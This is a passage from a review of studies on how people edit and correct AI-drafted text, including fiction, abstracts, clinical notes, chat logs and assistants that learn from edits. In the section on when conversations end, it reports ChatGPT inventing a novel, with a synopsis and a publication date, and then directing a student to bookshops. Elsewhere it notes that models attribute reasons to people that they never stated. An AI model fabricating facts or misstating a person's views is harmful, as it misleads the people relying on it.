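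An edit by one professional is therefore moderate evidence that something was wrong with a passage and weaker evidence of how to fix it. Edit distance is also a noisy measure of a draft's quality, even when professionals do the editing. The writers changed more in paragraphs they had rated lower, but the correlation was only −0.31, so the ratings account for about a tenth of the variation in how much they changed.

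### What the seven categories leave out

The writers used "Other" for only 10 of their 8,035 edits, and all of them told the researchers that the categories were complete. The categories may be complete for improving a paragraph of fiction, but none of them covers correcting a false claim, softening an overstated one or restoring a condition the draft left out. The paragraphs did not state anyone's view, so the writers never had to correct how a view was stated.

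In the comment on Mill Road, a professional might mark "It is vital for our town" as a cliché and find a fresher way to call the cycle lane vital. A resident who finds the lane merely useful needs a weaker claim, even if the wording is stale. The professional also wouldn't notice that the condition about the bus stop is missing, because nothing in the draft hints at it.

Professionals could also invent details, which the resident's editor could not do. One writer replaced "a brief reprieve from the unsaid words that floated between them" with "time to think of what to say" and added that the character hadn't told the others her boyfriend was black. The new version is more specific because the writer made up a fact. In a text about a real person's opinion, only that person could supply such a detail, and adding it would be a new-information correction.

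Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that 70% of the edits other than deletions preserved the meaning. They counted an edit as meaning-preserving if an automatic similarity score exceeded 0.6, a cutoff they chose after reading 100 edits and describe as fuzzy. Even if the estimate is right, about 1,900 edits changed the meaning. Such changes are acceptable in a fictional story.

Some of the advice would do harm if an assistant applied it to opinions. One writer complained that the models kept using "seem to", and recommended "amplified" over "seemed to amplify" unless there was a specific doubt. That exception rarely matters in fiction, but it can matter in a comment to a council. "The plan seems to ignore bus users" is a weaker claim than "the plan ignores bus users", and the person may have chosen it deliberately.

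### Who edits more

Experience affects how much people change. For *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2026), Hazra, Majumder and colleagues asked 297 people with backgrounds in computer science to edit abstracts of published papers. Some received the published abstract, and others received one that GPT-4o had written from the paper's content. Half of the participants learned whether a person or an AI had written their abstract. Each could earn a $15 bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted the edited version.

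Participants who did not know the source changed an average of 245 characters in AI abstracts and 310 in human ones. They found the AI abstracts slightly easier to read (73 versus 68 out of 100), and people generally edited less when they found an abstract readable. Those with doctorates, however, edited the AI abstracts more heavily than the human ones. Hazra and colleagues infer that experience helps people see past fluent prose. That is plausible, but character counts don't show whether the extra edits removed real faults.

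People did not edit more when they knew the source. Average edits to human abstracts fell from 310 characters to 248, perhaps because participants deferred to experts. Edits to AI abstracts fell from 245 to 211, a difference that could be chance. The paper concludes that AI abstracts received more editing when people knew the source, but its own averages show less. Those averages fit better with the UK experiments, where warning people about AI also didn't lead to more correction.

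When participants did not know the source, those editing AI abstracts used fewer nouns made from verbs, such as "manipulation" from "manipulate", and kept successive sentences on the same topic more consistently than those editing human abstracts. Of the six participants interviewed, those who had edited AI text talked about simplifying it, while those who had edited human text talked about reorganising it. Much of the model's style survived the editing, as it did in the personal letters, and Pangram still classified about 80% of the edited AI abstracts as AI-written.

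In *Exploring EFL Secondary Students' AI-generated Text Editing While Composition Writing*, Woo, Yu and Guo (2025) studied screen recordings of 25 secondary school students in Hong Kong who were writing an article in English as a foreign language with help from chatbots. They sorted 266 edits into 15 types in seven categories. The students inserted text 68 times, deleted AI text without replacing it 58 times and replaced AI text with their own words 44 times, though only 12 of the 25 students made such replacements.

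Woo and colleagues see the number of edits as a sign that students evaluate AI text instead of accepting it passively. The count may overstate this, because pasting in a complete article counts as an insertion and some deletions removed leftovers such as the heading "Introduction". Seven students began by pasting in a whole article or template and then edited it, while the other 18 built their text piece by piece. The codes also don't show why students made each change. A student who changes "The Event" to "It" may be fixing a repetition or avoiding a phrase they find pompous.

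In another 56 edits, about a fifth of the total, students accepted suggestions from Apple's keyboard or Google Docs. They hadn't asked for these suggestions, which appeared while they were typing their own words. The accepted words look like the student's in the finished text, so an assistant that learned a student's vocabulary from that text would also learn some words that the software suggested.

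### Complaints about formality and jargon

People complain that drafts are too casual or too formal. In *Rambler in the Wild*, one participant asked for formal, grammatical writing that kept the meaning. Another asked for a more relaxed tone and "words easy to understand it's my diary don't be too serious". The second request is unusually helpful because it includes the reason. If the person hadn't mentioned the diary, an assistant might conclude that they always want simple words and use them in a job application.

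Clinicians sometimes replace a draft's plain wording with more clinical language. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 200 medical notes that two commercial tools had drafted from conversations between clinicians and patients. Of 713 edited passages, 7.2% contained a swap between everyday and technical words, such as "pain" to "myalgia". Clinicians also changed "she's doing okay" to "patient reports stable condition". Corrections of clinical content were far more common, with tests and orders changed in 40.0% of the passages and symptoms in 30.3%.

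The same group interviewed 30 clinicians for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026). Of these, 26 talked about making notes more professional or quicker to review, and 17 about keeping them accurate. The interview categories are broader than the codes for edits, and the samples differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that people's complaints may be a poor guide to what they most often have to fix.

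The clinicians' reasons concerned both their readers and their own standing. One said they ask patients about "black stool" but that the note should use the medical term, "melena". Another, a subspecialist, said the drafts "sounded like an internal medicine doctor". Some wanted plainer language in the summaries that patients take home. A clinician may therefore need technical words in one document and everyday words in another about the same visit.

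Many changes of register also change the claim. Guo and colleagues define swaps between everyday and technical words as preserving meaning, but "myalgia" means muscle pain, which is narrower than "pain". A clinician who changed "a disintegrating disc" to "a bulging disc" was using standard terminology but also describing a less alarming condition. One participant in the abstract study replaced "circumvents" with "overcomes", which is plainer, but overcoming a limitation is a greater achievement than getting round it.

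Hedges raise the same problem. In 4.1% of the passages, clinicians changed how certain a statement sounded, for instance from "due to" to "likely due to". One clinician complained that the draft stated a diagnosis as definite when they had told the patient "possibly". Correcting that restores what the clinician said. But another had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" as legal protection, in case the patient did turn out to have it. That hedge may reflect the risk of being sued more than the clinician's own doubt. An assistant that took it as a general preference for caution might weaken claims that the same clinician wanted to make firmly in a letter to a newspaper.

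People outside a profession are more likely to find a draft too technical. Suppose the Mill Road resident also opposes a plan to widen the road, and the notes include "it'll just fill up again". The model writes, "Widening the road would generate induced demand." Induced demand is the planners' term for the extra trips people make because new road space makes driving easier. The resident replies, "Too much jargon."

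The resident may be thinking of the audience. The council's transport officers know the term, but neighbours who read the comment online may not. In that case a short explanation would help, and a version for the officers could keep the term.

The resident may instead dislike claiming expertise they don't have. Readers do make such inferences. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, readers thought writers were much better educated when AI had helped with the text. Someone who uses planners' language at a public meeting may have to answer a planner's questions. Adding an explanation of induced demand would make this worse, because the resident would seem to be teaching the subject.

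The term "induced demand" may also commit the resident to the theory that widening the road causes the extra traffic. The resident may instead think the road will fill up whether or not the council widens it, because a developer is building hundreds of houses nearby. If the assistant replaced the term with a plain definition, such as "a wider road makes more people drive", it would satisfy the request for simpler words but still give a reason that the resident doesn't hold. The original phrase, "it'll just fill up again", doesn't specify a cause.

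A direct edit might distinguish these cases better than the complaint does. A resident who writes "if you make it wider, more people will drive" accepts the theory and objects only to the vocabulary, while one who writes "it'll fill up as soon as the new houses are finished" rejects the theory. One who restores the words from the notes could have any of the three objections, but restoring those words deals with all of them. So when someone complains about jargon, an assistant should first check whether they have already said the same thing in their own words, and then look for a simpler synonym if they haven't.

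## Corrections recorded in everyday chatbot use

People make complaints like "too much jargon" in ordinary conversations with chatbots, and some of those conversations are public. Unlike participants in most experiments, these people wanted the text for their own use. The logs also include what they told the model before complaining, so a reader can check whether a correction repeats something they had already said. But chat logs contain few direct edits, since people who fix a draft by hand usually copy it into another program first.

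### Which edit requests a model can predict

Kikuta took edit requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between ChatGPT models and people who shared their logs in return for free access. Kikuta discarded conversations that were toxic, contained redacted details, were mostly not in English or looked automated, which left 97,965. A model read each conversation three times and listed the messages in which the user asked for a change to the text or code the assistant had just produced. Kikuta kept the last such message if it was the same in all three readings and the assistant's reply contained a changed version. Kikuta then kept one request per user, which left 12,298. One person checked 100 of these and judged 93 to be clear edit requests.

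Eight models then read conversations up to the edit request and wrote five guesses at what the user would ask for. Another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, broke each real request into small edits and counted a guess as correct only if it included all of them. The results come from the 1,136 most recent requests, made between January and July 2025.

The best model, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, predicted the user's complaint with its first guess in 28% of cases and with at least one of its five guesses in 47%. Guessing the same five popular requests every time, such as "make it shorter and more concise", succeeded in 17%. So a conversation often contains enough information to predict the complaint.

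Predicting a request correctly doesn't mean the model could have written the right draft in the first place. The predictors had the information that a request was coming, which a model doesn't have when it writes a draft. The five guesses can also conflict, since a draft can't be both shorter and more detailed. The 28% for the first guess is closer to what a model could have fixed unprompted, but is probably still too high. A 2026 model was also reading drafts by ChatGPT models from early 2025, so it may have predicted complaints about mistakes that newer models no longer make.

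Some wrong guesses concerned tone. One user wanted a description that was "not so conversational", but the predictor had guessed the opposite, that the user would find the wording robotic and ask for something more natural.

Short requests were much easier to predict than long ones. gpt-6.1-sol matched 64% of requests of up to 30 characters and 26% of those over 70. This is partly due to the scoring, because a guess has to cover every edit in a request and long requests tend to contain more edits. But requests that state a condition or a reason are usually long, so the requests that reveal most about a person's position are probably among the hardest to predict.

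### Requests that add something new

Whether the request introduced new information made an even larger difference. gpt-6.1-sol's five guesses included the right one in 57% of cases when the request contained only what the conversation stated or implied, but in only 18% when it introduced something new, such as a name, a constraint or a goal. The request to add the regular Monday meeting to an email about a training session introduced something new, since a model could guess at most that the email needed a time and place.

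Kikuta doesn't give the share of requests that brought new information, but the success rates imply it. If the share is s, then

0.57 × (1 − s) + 0.18 × s = 0.47

which makes s equal to 0.10/0.39, or about 26%. Rounding in the published rates allows anything from 23 to 28%, and the second-best model's rates give 24%. So about a quarter of these edit requests added something new.

That quarter includes things a model could have guessed. One user asked for drinks and sweet treats to go with a set of menus, and a predictor had suggested adding desserts and drinks. Requests like this may account for much of the 18%. Facts about a person's life are harder to guess.

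The remaining three-quarters aren't all repairs either. A request for a shorter text adds no facts about the subject, but it does show what the person wants. The model may have had as little information about that preference as it had about the Monday meeting.

The same comparison with earlier messages also works for sentences that people insert by hand. It showed that the condition the Mill Road resident restored had appeared in an earlier message, while the clause about the mother was new. Other insertions are harder to classify.

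Suppose the resident inserts "cyclists would no longer have to ride among the buses". A model could have worked that out from what a cycle lane is for, so the draft may have been too thin. But if the model had added the sentence unasked, it would have attributed to the resident a reason they had never stated, as models often did with the French citizens' contributions. An assistant that tries to anticipate such insertions will sometimes save the person work, but it will also misstate some people's reasons.

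New information may be more common in direct edits than in edit requests, because people who want to add a fact often already know the exact words.

Code was the most common kind of output in Kikuta's sample, followed by documents. The best model's success rate was 40 to 50% for each of the six most common kinds, so code doesn't explain the overall result. Kikuta doesn't report separate results for texts that state the user's own view. The model that judged the matches agreed with a human on 93 of 100 comparisons. A model also decided which requests brought new information, but Kikuta didn't check those decisions manually, so the estimate of a quarter is less certain than the 47%. The sample includes only the last edit request in each conversation, and earlier requests may already have fixed the more obvious problems.

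### "No, I meant"

Users sometimes say outright that the model misunderstood. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* examined 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT histories of 36 US undergraduates, from December 2022 to January 2024. The paper has a category for messages that repair an earlier request, which typically begin with "I mean" or "no I meant".

Someone who replies "no" to a draft is rejecting the model's reading of the request. Such a reply is better evidence that the draft was not what the person intended than a request to shorten it, since people can like a draft and still want it shorter.

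These corrections still leave it unclear when the person decided what they wanted. One student wrote, "no i mean about me. I am in college studying computer science", and asked for a sample script. The message implies that the student had wanted this all along, and perhaps they had. But people also discover what they want by reading a draft that gets it wrong, and then they might write the same message. The detail about studying computer science may also be new, in which case the model misread the request partly because the student had left that detail out.

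Requests about single words can be ambiguous too. Another student, polishing some text, wrote, "dont say improved, make it like worked or somethin better". The student may have been correcting an overstatement, since "improved" implies a result and "worked" implies only effort. Or the student may just have wanted a less tired verb.

Blunt objections were rare. The word "wrong" appeared in 80 of the messages, less than 1%, and "are you sure" appeared in six. Some of the 80 may not be complaints about an answer, since students also ask what is wrong with their code.

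### Whether complaints help a model improve

Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from such messages. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, count four kinds of message as negative feedback: rewording the request, saying the answer is wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for clarification. In 109 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, and little of it was praise. Mysore and colleagues found explicit praise or displeasure in only a few per cent of sessions, but Liu, Zhang and Choi's broader definition also counts merely rewording a request.

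To test whether feedback is useful, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to requests where the user had complained about an earlier answer. It wrote one from the original request alone and the other from the request, that earlier answer and the complaint. The two were then compared using a reward model, a program that scores answers as people might rate them. In conversations from a site where people try out and compare models, the answer that used the complaint scored higher in 48% of cases when the reward model was given the complaint, and in 19% when it was given only the original request.

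The 19% is weak evidence of whether the person got what they wanted. If someone has asked the model to cut a section, the new answer will look incomplete to a reader who doesn't know about the request. The 48% is stronger evidence against feedback, but the comparison was flawed because GPT-4o-mini saw the old answer only when it also saw the complaint. Weaker models had written most of the old answers, and GPT-4o-mini may have stayed too close to them.

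Training on the new answers also had mixed results. Liu and colleagues trained two small models on sets of 20,000 answers and tested them on two benchmarks. On MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, answers that used the complaints produced better models in three of four comparisons and made almost no difference in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, they produced worse models in all four. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because WildBench users already state clearly what they want, and a model trained to infer unspoken wishes may follow their requests less closely. Such a model could also follow someone's careful notes for a letter less closely.

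Some of the noise came from how feedback was detected. On the hand-labelled conversations, 61% of the messages that the detection program flagged were feedback, and it found only 36% of all feedback messages. Another likely source is new information that people add when they complain. If they do this often, as in Kikuta's sample, some training examples would have paired a request with an answer containing facts that the request didn't support.

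In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that feedback is useful and that the usual tests fail to show it. They took 1,000 answers that real users had complained about, and had a large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) revise each answer with and without the complaint. The models saw the old answer both times, which removes the flaw in the earlier comparison. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checked whether each revision had resolved the user's complaint.

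| Model revising the answer | Resolved without the complaint | Resolved with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

The large model fixed most of the problems without being shown the user's complaint, which fits Kikuta's finding that models can predict many edit requests. Both models still did better when shown the complaint.

More specific complaints led models to fix more errors. In a second test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers to hard questions, many of them about code or mathematics, and had a model write complaints as a hurried user might. A complaint that gave the correct version raised the share of errors fixed by 9 percentage points for the large model and 32 for the small one. The gains were about 6 and 17 points when the complaint only named the problem, and about 3 and 10 when it only said the answer was wrong. Telling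 an assistant "it's only a painted lane" is therefore likely to help more than "that's not right".

### Model judges that miss corrections

Gemini 3.1 Pro also compared the two revisions of each answer directly, this time with the complaint withheld. It picked the revision made without the complaint more often, by 55% to 33% for the large model and 52% to 35% for the small one.

In some cases, only the revision that used the complaint fixed the problem, so the judge should have chosen it. The judge chose that revision in 34% of 215 such cases for the large model and 54% of 274 for the small one.

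Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the judge favored polished writing. They sorted revisions of the answers with planted errors and found that those made with a complaint more often improved the content, while those made without one more often improved the style. Suppose the Mill Road resident complains that "vital" is too strong. If one revision changes it to "useful" and another keeps "vital" but has a smoother opening, a judge that hasn't seen the complaint has no reason to prefer the first.

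The results for real complaints depend on a model's check of whether a revision had resolved the problem, and that check was unreliable. When human annotators repeated it on 63 real cases, their agreement with the model had a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the 215 and 274 cases were therefore probably included by mistake, and some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be errors in the check. The improvement from 70% to 89% is uncertain for the same reason.

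The results for planted errors are more trustworthy because the kappa was 0.81. On these errors, the judge chose the only corrected version in 55% of cases for the large model and 81% for the small one. It still missed many corrections, especially of errors that a capable model had failed to find by itself.

The study also excluded most complaints about a person's own position. Don-Yehiya and colleagues wanted feedback that would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question, so they had a model remove the rest, which came to 52%. The model's instructions gave "I don't like your tone" and "Make it shorter" as examples of what to remove. The paper also gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. The resident's objection to "vital" would have been removed too, since a neighbour might well think the lane is vital.

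Feedback could help more with these personal complaints. A model can find an arithmetic error by rereading its answer, but neither it nor a judge could tell from the answer that this resident considers the lane merely useful. The study did not test this, but it says such feedback might be useful for personalisation.

The two papers conflict less than they appear to, because they measured different things. Liu and colleagues found that complaints often didn't lead to better answers by a general standard. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revised answers more often did what the user had asked, which matters more for an assistant that writes in one person's name. A developer who used only a general-purpose judge could conclude that such an assistant was learning nothing from corrections when its drafts were getting closer to what people meant.

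### Clinicians' replies to patients

Hospitals that use AI to draft replies to patients can keep both the draft and the message the clinician sent. These records show direct edits, which chat logs lack, and come from work where a mistake could harm someone.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) covers 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital in 2024. GPT-4 drafted a reply to each patient's message, and the clinician chose whether to start from the draft or from a blank page. They started from the draft in 529 cases (58%). In 227 of those, or about a quarter of all replies, at least 10% of the wording matched the draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) reports similar results from trials elsewhere, with low use of drafted replies and a near-universal need for edits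 before sending.

The writers in the main UK experiment, by contrast, left 77% of drafts unchanged. The higher stakes may explain some of the difference, but the drafts were also produced differently. The UK models had received the writer's opinion in some form. GPT-4 had the patient's message and parts of the medical record, but the clinician hadn't asked for a draft or told it what to say.

The Dutch figures may misstate how much clinicians edited. By a second measure of shared words, replies below the 10% threshold still overlapped with their drafts by 58%, compared with 16% for replies that clinicians had started from a blank page, so some clinicians may have kept more of the draft than the threshold suggests. The paper also reports that 18% of words were "adjusted" in replies above the threshold. However, its formula compares only the lengths of the draft and the reply, so a clinician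 who replaced every word without changing the length would score zero.

Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues print one draft alongside the reply the clinician sent. The patient had caught norovirus and was due to send in a stool sample. The draft said the virus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks after the symptoms and advised sending the sample after that.

| What the clinician changed | Probable kind of correction |
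|---|---|
| Added sympathy and good wishes | Register or personal style |
| Advised waiting four weeks | Content of the advice |
| Mentioned that the sample was for a calprotectin test, which checks for bowel inflammation | Possibly new, depending on what the model had seen of the record |
| Said that a high value might lead to further cultures | New information about the clinician's plans |

Changing three weeks to four is a small edit to the reply, but it affects what the patient does. The clinician may have thought the draft was wrong or just wanted a safety margin, but the researchers didn't collect reasons for edits.

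A draft can need heavy editing without being bad. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written themselves, estimating how much of each draft a clinician could keep and how much they would have to add. They also treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, using 40 partly artificial patient messages that three clinicians had each answered. A colleague's reply would have saved only 24% of the editing, compared with 26% for the best AI drafts, which were by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

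These estimates assume that clinicians would insist on the reply they would have written alone. Real clinicians would probably accept more of a colleague's reply than that, since the UK writers often preferred the AI's paragraph to their own. But the comparison shows how much competent people differ when they answer the same message. An assistant could write as well as a colleague and still get many corrections from someone who wanted their own version.

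Some differences between clinicians and models were systematic. The table shows how many replies contained each kind of content. Three small models with minimal instructions wrote the drafts.

| Content | Clinicians' replies | Models' drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% |
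| Empathy | 85% | 94% |

The models usually gave an assessment and a plan, while clinicians often asked for more information first. A clinician who replaces an assessment with a question may agree with the assessment but think it premature. An assistant that learned only to write a different assessment would miss why the clinician made the edit.

Clinicians change less of a draft when the model works from their own conversations. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026) reports on notes that a model drafted from consultations. Data on editing were available for 960 notes, about an eighth of the total. In these, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of the notes untouched.

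Each physician's average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Specialty explains some of this variation, since the median was 8% for notes in family practice and 34% in ear, nose and throat medicine. Personal habits may explain more. A physician who changes 2% of the words may be getting accurate notes or may rarely check them.

### When the conversation ends

Chat logs don't show why people stop asking for changes. One student in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* was looking for recent young-adult fiction, and ChatGPT invented a novel, with a synopsis and publication date. When the student asked where to find it, ChatGPT suggested bookshops or libraries. The student then asked one unrelated question and left. The paper describes this and similar endings as a quiet loss of trust, but the student may have believed the answer and gone to look for the book.

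Each request in Kikuta's sample was the last edit request in its conversation. Some users presumably stopped because they were satisfied with the next version. Others may have lost patience, or pasted the text into an email and fixed the rest themselves.

Those later edits can be the most important. If the Dutch clinician had used an ordinary chatbot, the log would include the advice to wait up to three weeks, but not that the patient was told four. An assistant learning from the log could treat the three-week advice as accepted.

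The edits missing from the chat log may also differ in kind from the recorded ones. Typing "less formal" into a chat is easy, but restoring a condition the draft left out may be quicker by hand. If a resident did both, the log would show only the complaint about tone.

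## Tests of assistants that learn from edits

An assistant built into an email program or word processor can compare its draft with the text the person keeps, which reveals edits that never reach a chat log. In principle, it can use the comparison to write a better draft next time. Researchers have tested this mainly on simulated users, which are models told to edit drafts as a person with given preferences would.

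### Keeping notes on a person's preferences

Much of this work builds on CIPHER, a method that Gao and colleagues introduced in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. CIPHER doesn't retrain the model. It keeps written notes on what the person seems to prefer and adds the relevant ones to the model's instructions. Every request goes through the same steps:

1. The assistant computes an embedding of the request and its source material, then finds the one or five most similar past requests.
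2. It retrieves the preference stored with each of them and, if there are several, has the model merge them into one description.
3. The model writes a draft, with an instruction to follow that description.
4. The person edits the draft or leaves it alone.
5. If the edit is larger than a set threshold, the model compares the two texts and describes a preference that would explain the change. Otherwise, the assistant keeps the description it has just used.
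6. The assistant stores the description with the embedding of the request.

After the Mill Road comment, the assistant might store the note "plain, everyday wording" with the embedding of a comment to a council. It would probably retrieve that note when drafting a comment on the library's opening hours, but not when drafting a birthday message.

Step 5 treats an almost unedited draft as confirmation. Gao and colleagues did this because a model asked to explain an empty edit would infer that the person has no preferences. But if someone overlooks a mistake, the note that caused it counts as confirmed, and the assistant will use it again.

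Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summarising documents and on writing emails from notes, with 200 requests for each task. GPT-4 wrote the drafts and also simulated the user, whose hidden preferences depended on the source of the text. For example, news articles had to be retold as playful stories for young children, Wikipedia pages as brief bullet points, and film reviews as questions and answers. Emails about personal problems had to be informal with no closing, and reports to superiors had to be structured and respectful. The assistant was never told the source of a text.

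The table shows the total edit distance over the 200 requests, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words) and averaged over three runs.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all requests, inferred from early edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One preference for all requests, updated after every edit | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits shown to the model | 38,560 | 32,405 |
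| The same, with the model inferring a preference first | 40,747 | 24,292 |
| CIPHER, using five past requests | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about a third for summaries and two-thirds for emails. With a different embedding model, the email editing total fell to 8,391, a 73% reduction. The two methods that learned a single preference for everything did worse on summaries than no learning at all, by 35% and 20%, apparently because they applied lessons in the wrong place.

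Less editing didn't always mean that the assistant had understood the user better. Gao and colleagues checked how often the description CIPHER used was closer to the correct hidden preference than to the preferences for other sources. Guessing would pass this check 25% of the time. The version whose emails needed the least editing passed only 36% of the time, the lowest rate of the four versions.

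Some descriptions also contained preferences meant for other types of document. By request 193, CIPHER's description for research abstracts included bullet points, which the user had wanted only for Wikipedia pages. The assistant may have retrieved a Wikipedia note by mistake. A user with no instructions about bullet points had no reason to remove them from a draft.

Three people also edited drafts written by CIPHER and by a model that was given the true preference. They left 60% of CIPHER's drafts and 77% of the other model's unchanged. But the researchers had told them which preference to apply, so the test measured how well the drafts met an assigned preference and doesn't show that CIPHER can learn a real person's own preferences.

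### What an edited draft leaves in place

Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, criticise this test because the draft influences the user. In their example, a simulated user wants an article about hot dogs summarised for young children. The assistant has wrongly inferred that the user prefers questions and answers, and drafts the summary in that format. The user simplifies the words but keeps the question-and-answer format. Without seeing a draft, the same user writes two ordinary paragraphs.

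Anchoring means staying close to a draft because it is already there, even where one would have written something else. If someone simplifies a draft's wording but keeps a format they would not have chosen, comparing the draft with the edit would correctly suggest simpler words but would not show that the format was wrong.

Edit distance is also a noisy measure of whether a preference was met. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had a model write two haiku about hot dogs and one plain sentence. The two haiku were 17 edits apart, but one of them was 16 edits from the plain sentence. In Gao and colleagues' test, the correlation between edit distance and the accuracy of the inferred preference was −0.43. It shrank to −0.09 when the simulated user wrote its own text instead of editing.

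Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues built a test in which the assistant and a simulated user write separately, and the assistant learns from the user's text. A model scored how well each new draft met the user's true preferences, from −2 to 2. Drafts based on CIPHER's descriptions scored 0.14 on average. The researchers' method, PROSE, which revises its description several times, scored 1.07. Showing the assistant the user's past texts scored 1.37, and combining those texts with PROSE's description scored 1.49.

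A written description evidently leaves out something that the texts contain. The gap may be smaller for ordinary habits. The preferences in this test were deliberately odd, such as writing "&" for "and" or imitating old-time radio, and a model can easily copy such features from an example.

### Training on thorough and partial edits

Retraining the model on a large set of edits is the alternative to keeping notes. Misra and colleagues, whose theory treats an edit as a model answer, a comparison or a cost, tried this on the same two tasks with two kinds of simulated user. A strong user applies all of its hidden preferences in every edit. A weak user applies a random selection each time, like a resident who restores the bus-stop condition but leaves the jargon. The same final text would satisfy both, but the weak user's edits usually stop short of it.

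The training data contained 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each kind of user. After training, a small model (Llama 3.1 8B) wrote 200 new drafts per task, always for a strong user. The table shows the average edit distance divided by draft length. The columns show which kind of user's edits the model trained on.

| Training | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
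|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing a model during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation worked much better for summaries when the training edits were thorough. With partial edits it barely helped, as the theory predicts, because the model learns to reproduce half-corrected texts. Preference training worked better than imitation with partial edits, but on the strong user's summaries it did worse than no training, which the theory doesn't explain. Models trained on preferences tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers had to trim the output. They didn't test training that treats edits as a cost, because it was hard to implement.

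Combined training, which adds the imitation and preference objectives, produced the best summaries by a wide margin but barely improved emails when the training edits came from a weak user.

Choosing during use keeps all three trained models and picks one for each new draft. It picks the model with the lowest value of

average edit cost so far − α√(ln t / n)

where t is the number of the current draft, n is how many drafts that model has written, and α is a constant. The second term favours models that have had few chances. Suppose α is 0.2 and the assistant is about to write draft 105. One model has averaged 0.40 over 100 drafts and another 0.50 over 4. Their values are 0.36 and 0.28, so the second model gets another try.

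This method was not the best in any column. Misra and colleagues recommend it because its worst shortfall was smaller than any other method's, but combined training was nearly as good (0.161 against 0.159, over three runs). The main reason to choose during use is therefore that developers rarely know beforehand which kind of training will suit their users.

Misra and colleagues also tested the methods with a different user from the one in the training data, replacing the user model, Qwen 3 32B, with Llama 3.3 70B. Every method's output needed somewhat less editing than before, and the overall pattern was much the same. But the new user had the same hidden preferences as the old one, so the test shows that the results hold when someone edits differently but doesn't show whether they hold for people with other preferences.

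Even when preferences were fixed, the trained models sometimes mixed them up. One model learned to write summaries as questions and answers but did not reliably learn when to do so. It used that format for a research abstract when the user wanted emojis and foreshadowing, then wrote an ordinary summary when the user did want questions and answers.

### The same test with people

In both sets of experiments, the users had fixed preferences and checked every draft against them. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, examined how well results from such users match those from people.

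The first test was a simulation in which GPT-4o wrote and edited summaries of 20 short Wikipedia articles. Each simulated user edited for one audience: young children watching television, high-school students, busy managers, or young adults on social media. One assistant learned nothing from the edits, another was given the last five drafts with their edited versions, and a third kept a running list of inferred preferences. These methods were simplified and, unlike CIPHER, didn't search for similar past requests, because each user's audience never changed.

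After a single edit, both learning assistants outperformed the one that didn't learn, but they then stopped improving. The benefit varied by audience, and there was hardly any for managers, apparently because GPT-4o's default summaries already matched the model's own estimate of what managers wanted.

The human experiment used ten of the articles and two audiences, children and managers. Participants rated each draft from 0 to 100 for how well it suited the audience, then edited it in a text box. Of the 76 people recruited, 64 finished. Gröner and Chiou excluded 18 who took less than five minutes and another 16 who left the first summary unchanged. Of the remaining 30, 9 used an assistant with no learning, 13 used one with past edits and 8 used one with the running list.

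Drafts from the assistant that saw past edits didn't get significantly closer to what people wanted between the first summary and the last. Edits did get smaller with the assistant that used the running list. But all eight people in that group seemed to cut sentences with little or no rephrasing, and some answers showed signs of fatigue. That assistant also loaded more slowly, and more of its participants were excluded. People may therefore have made smaller edits because they put in less effort, not because the drafts were better. Gröner and Chiou conclude that learning from edits brought no benefit, which contradicts their simulation.

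Groups of 8 to 13 people are too small to support that conclusion, because a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected. There is better evidence that people edited differently from the simulated users. Summaries edited for children averaged 88 tokens when people edited them and 157 when GPT-4o did. GPT-4o's versions were also easier to read by a standard formula and less varied in vocabulary, though longer texts repeat more words anyway. When the researchers didn't first ask GPT-4o whether a summary was already suitable, it rewrote summaries that needed no change, whereas many people left drafts alone.

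The instructions told people not to take too long, which probably encouraged this. Still, the 16 people excluded for leaving the first summary unchanged made up about a third of those who had spent at least five minutes on the task. Including them didn't change the comparison between the assistants, but an assistant in everyday use can't exclude such people, so it needs a way to interpret drafts they leave unedited.

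People's ratings also correlated only weakly with how much they edited (−0.32). The correlation was nearly the same among the professional writers who edited fiction (−0.31).

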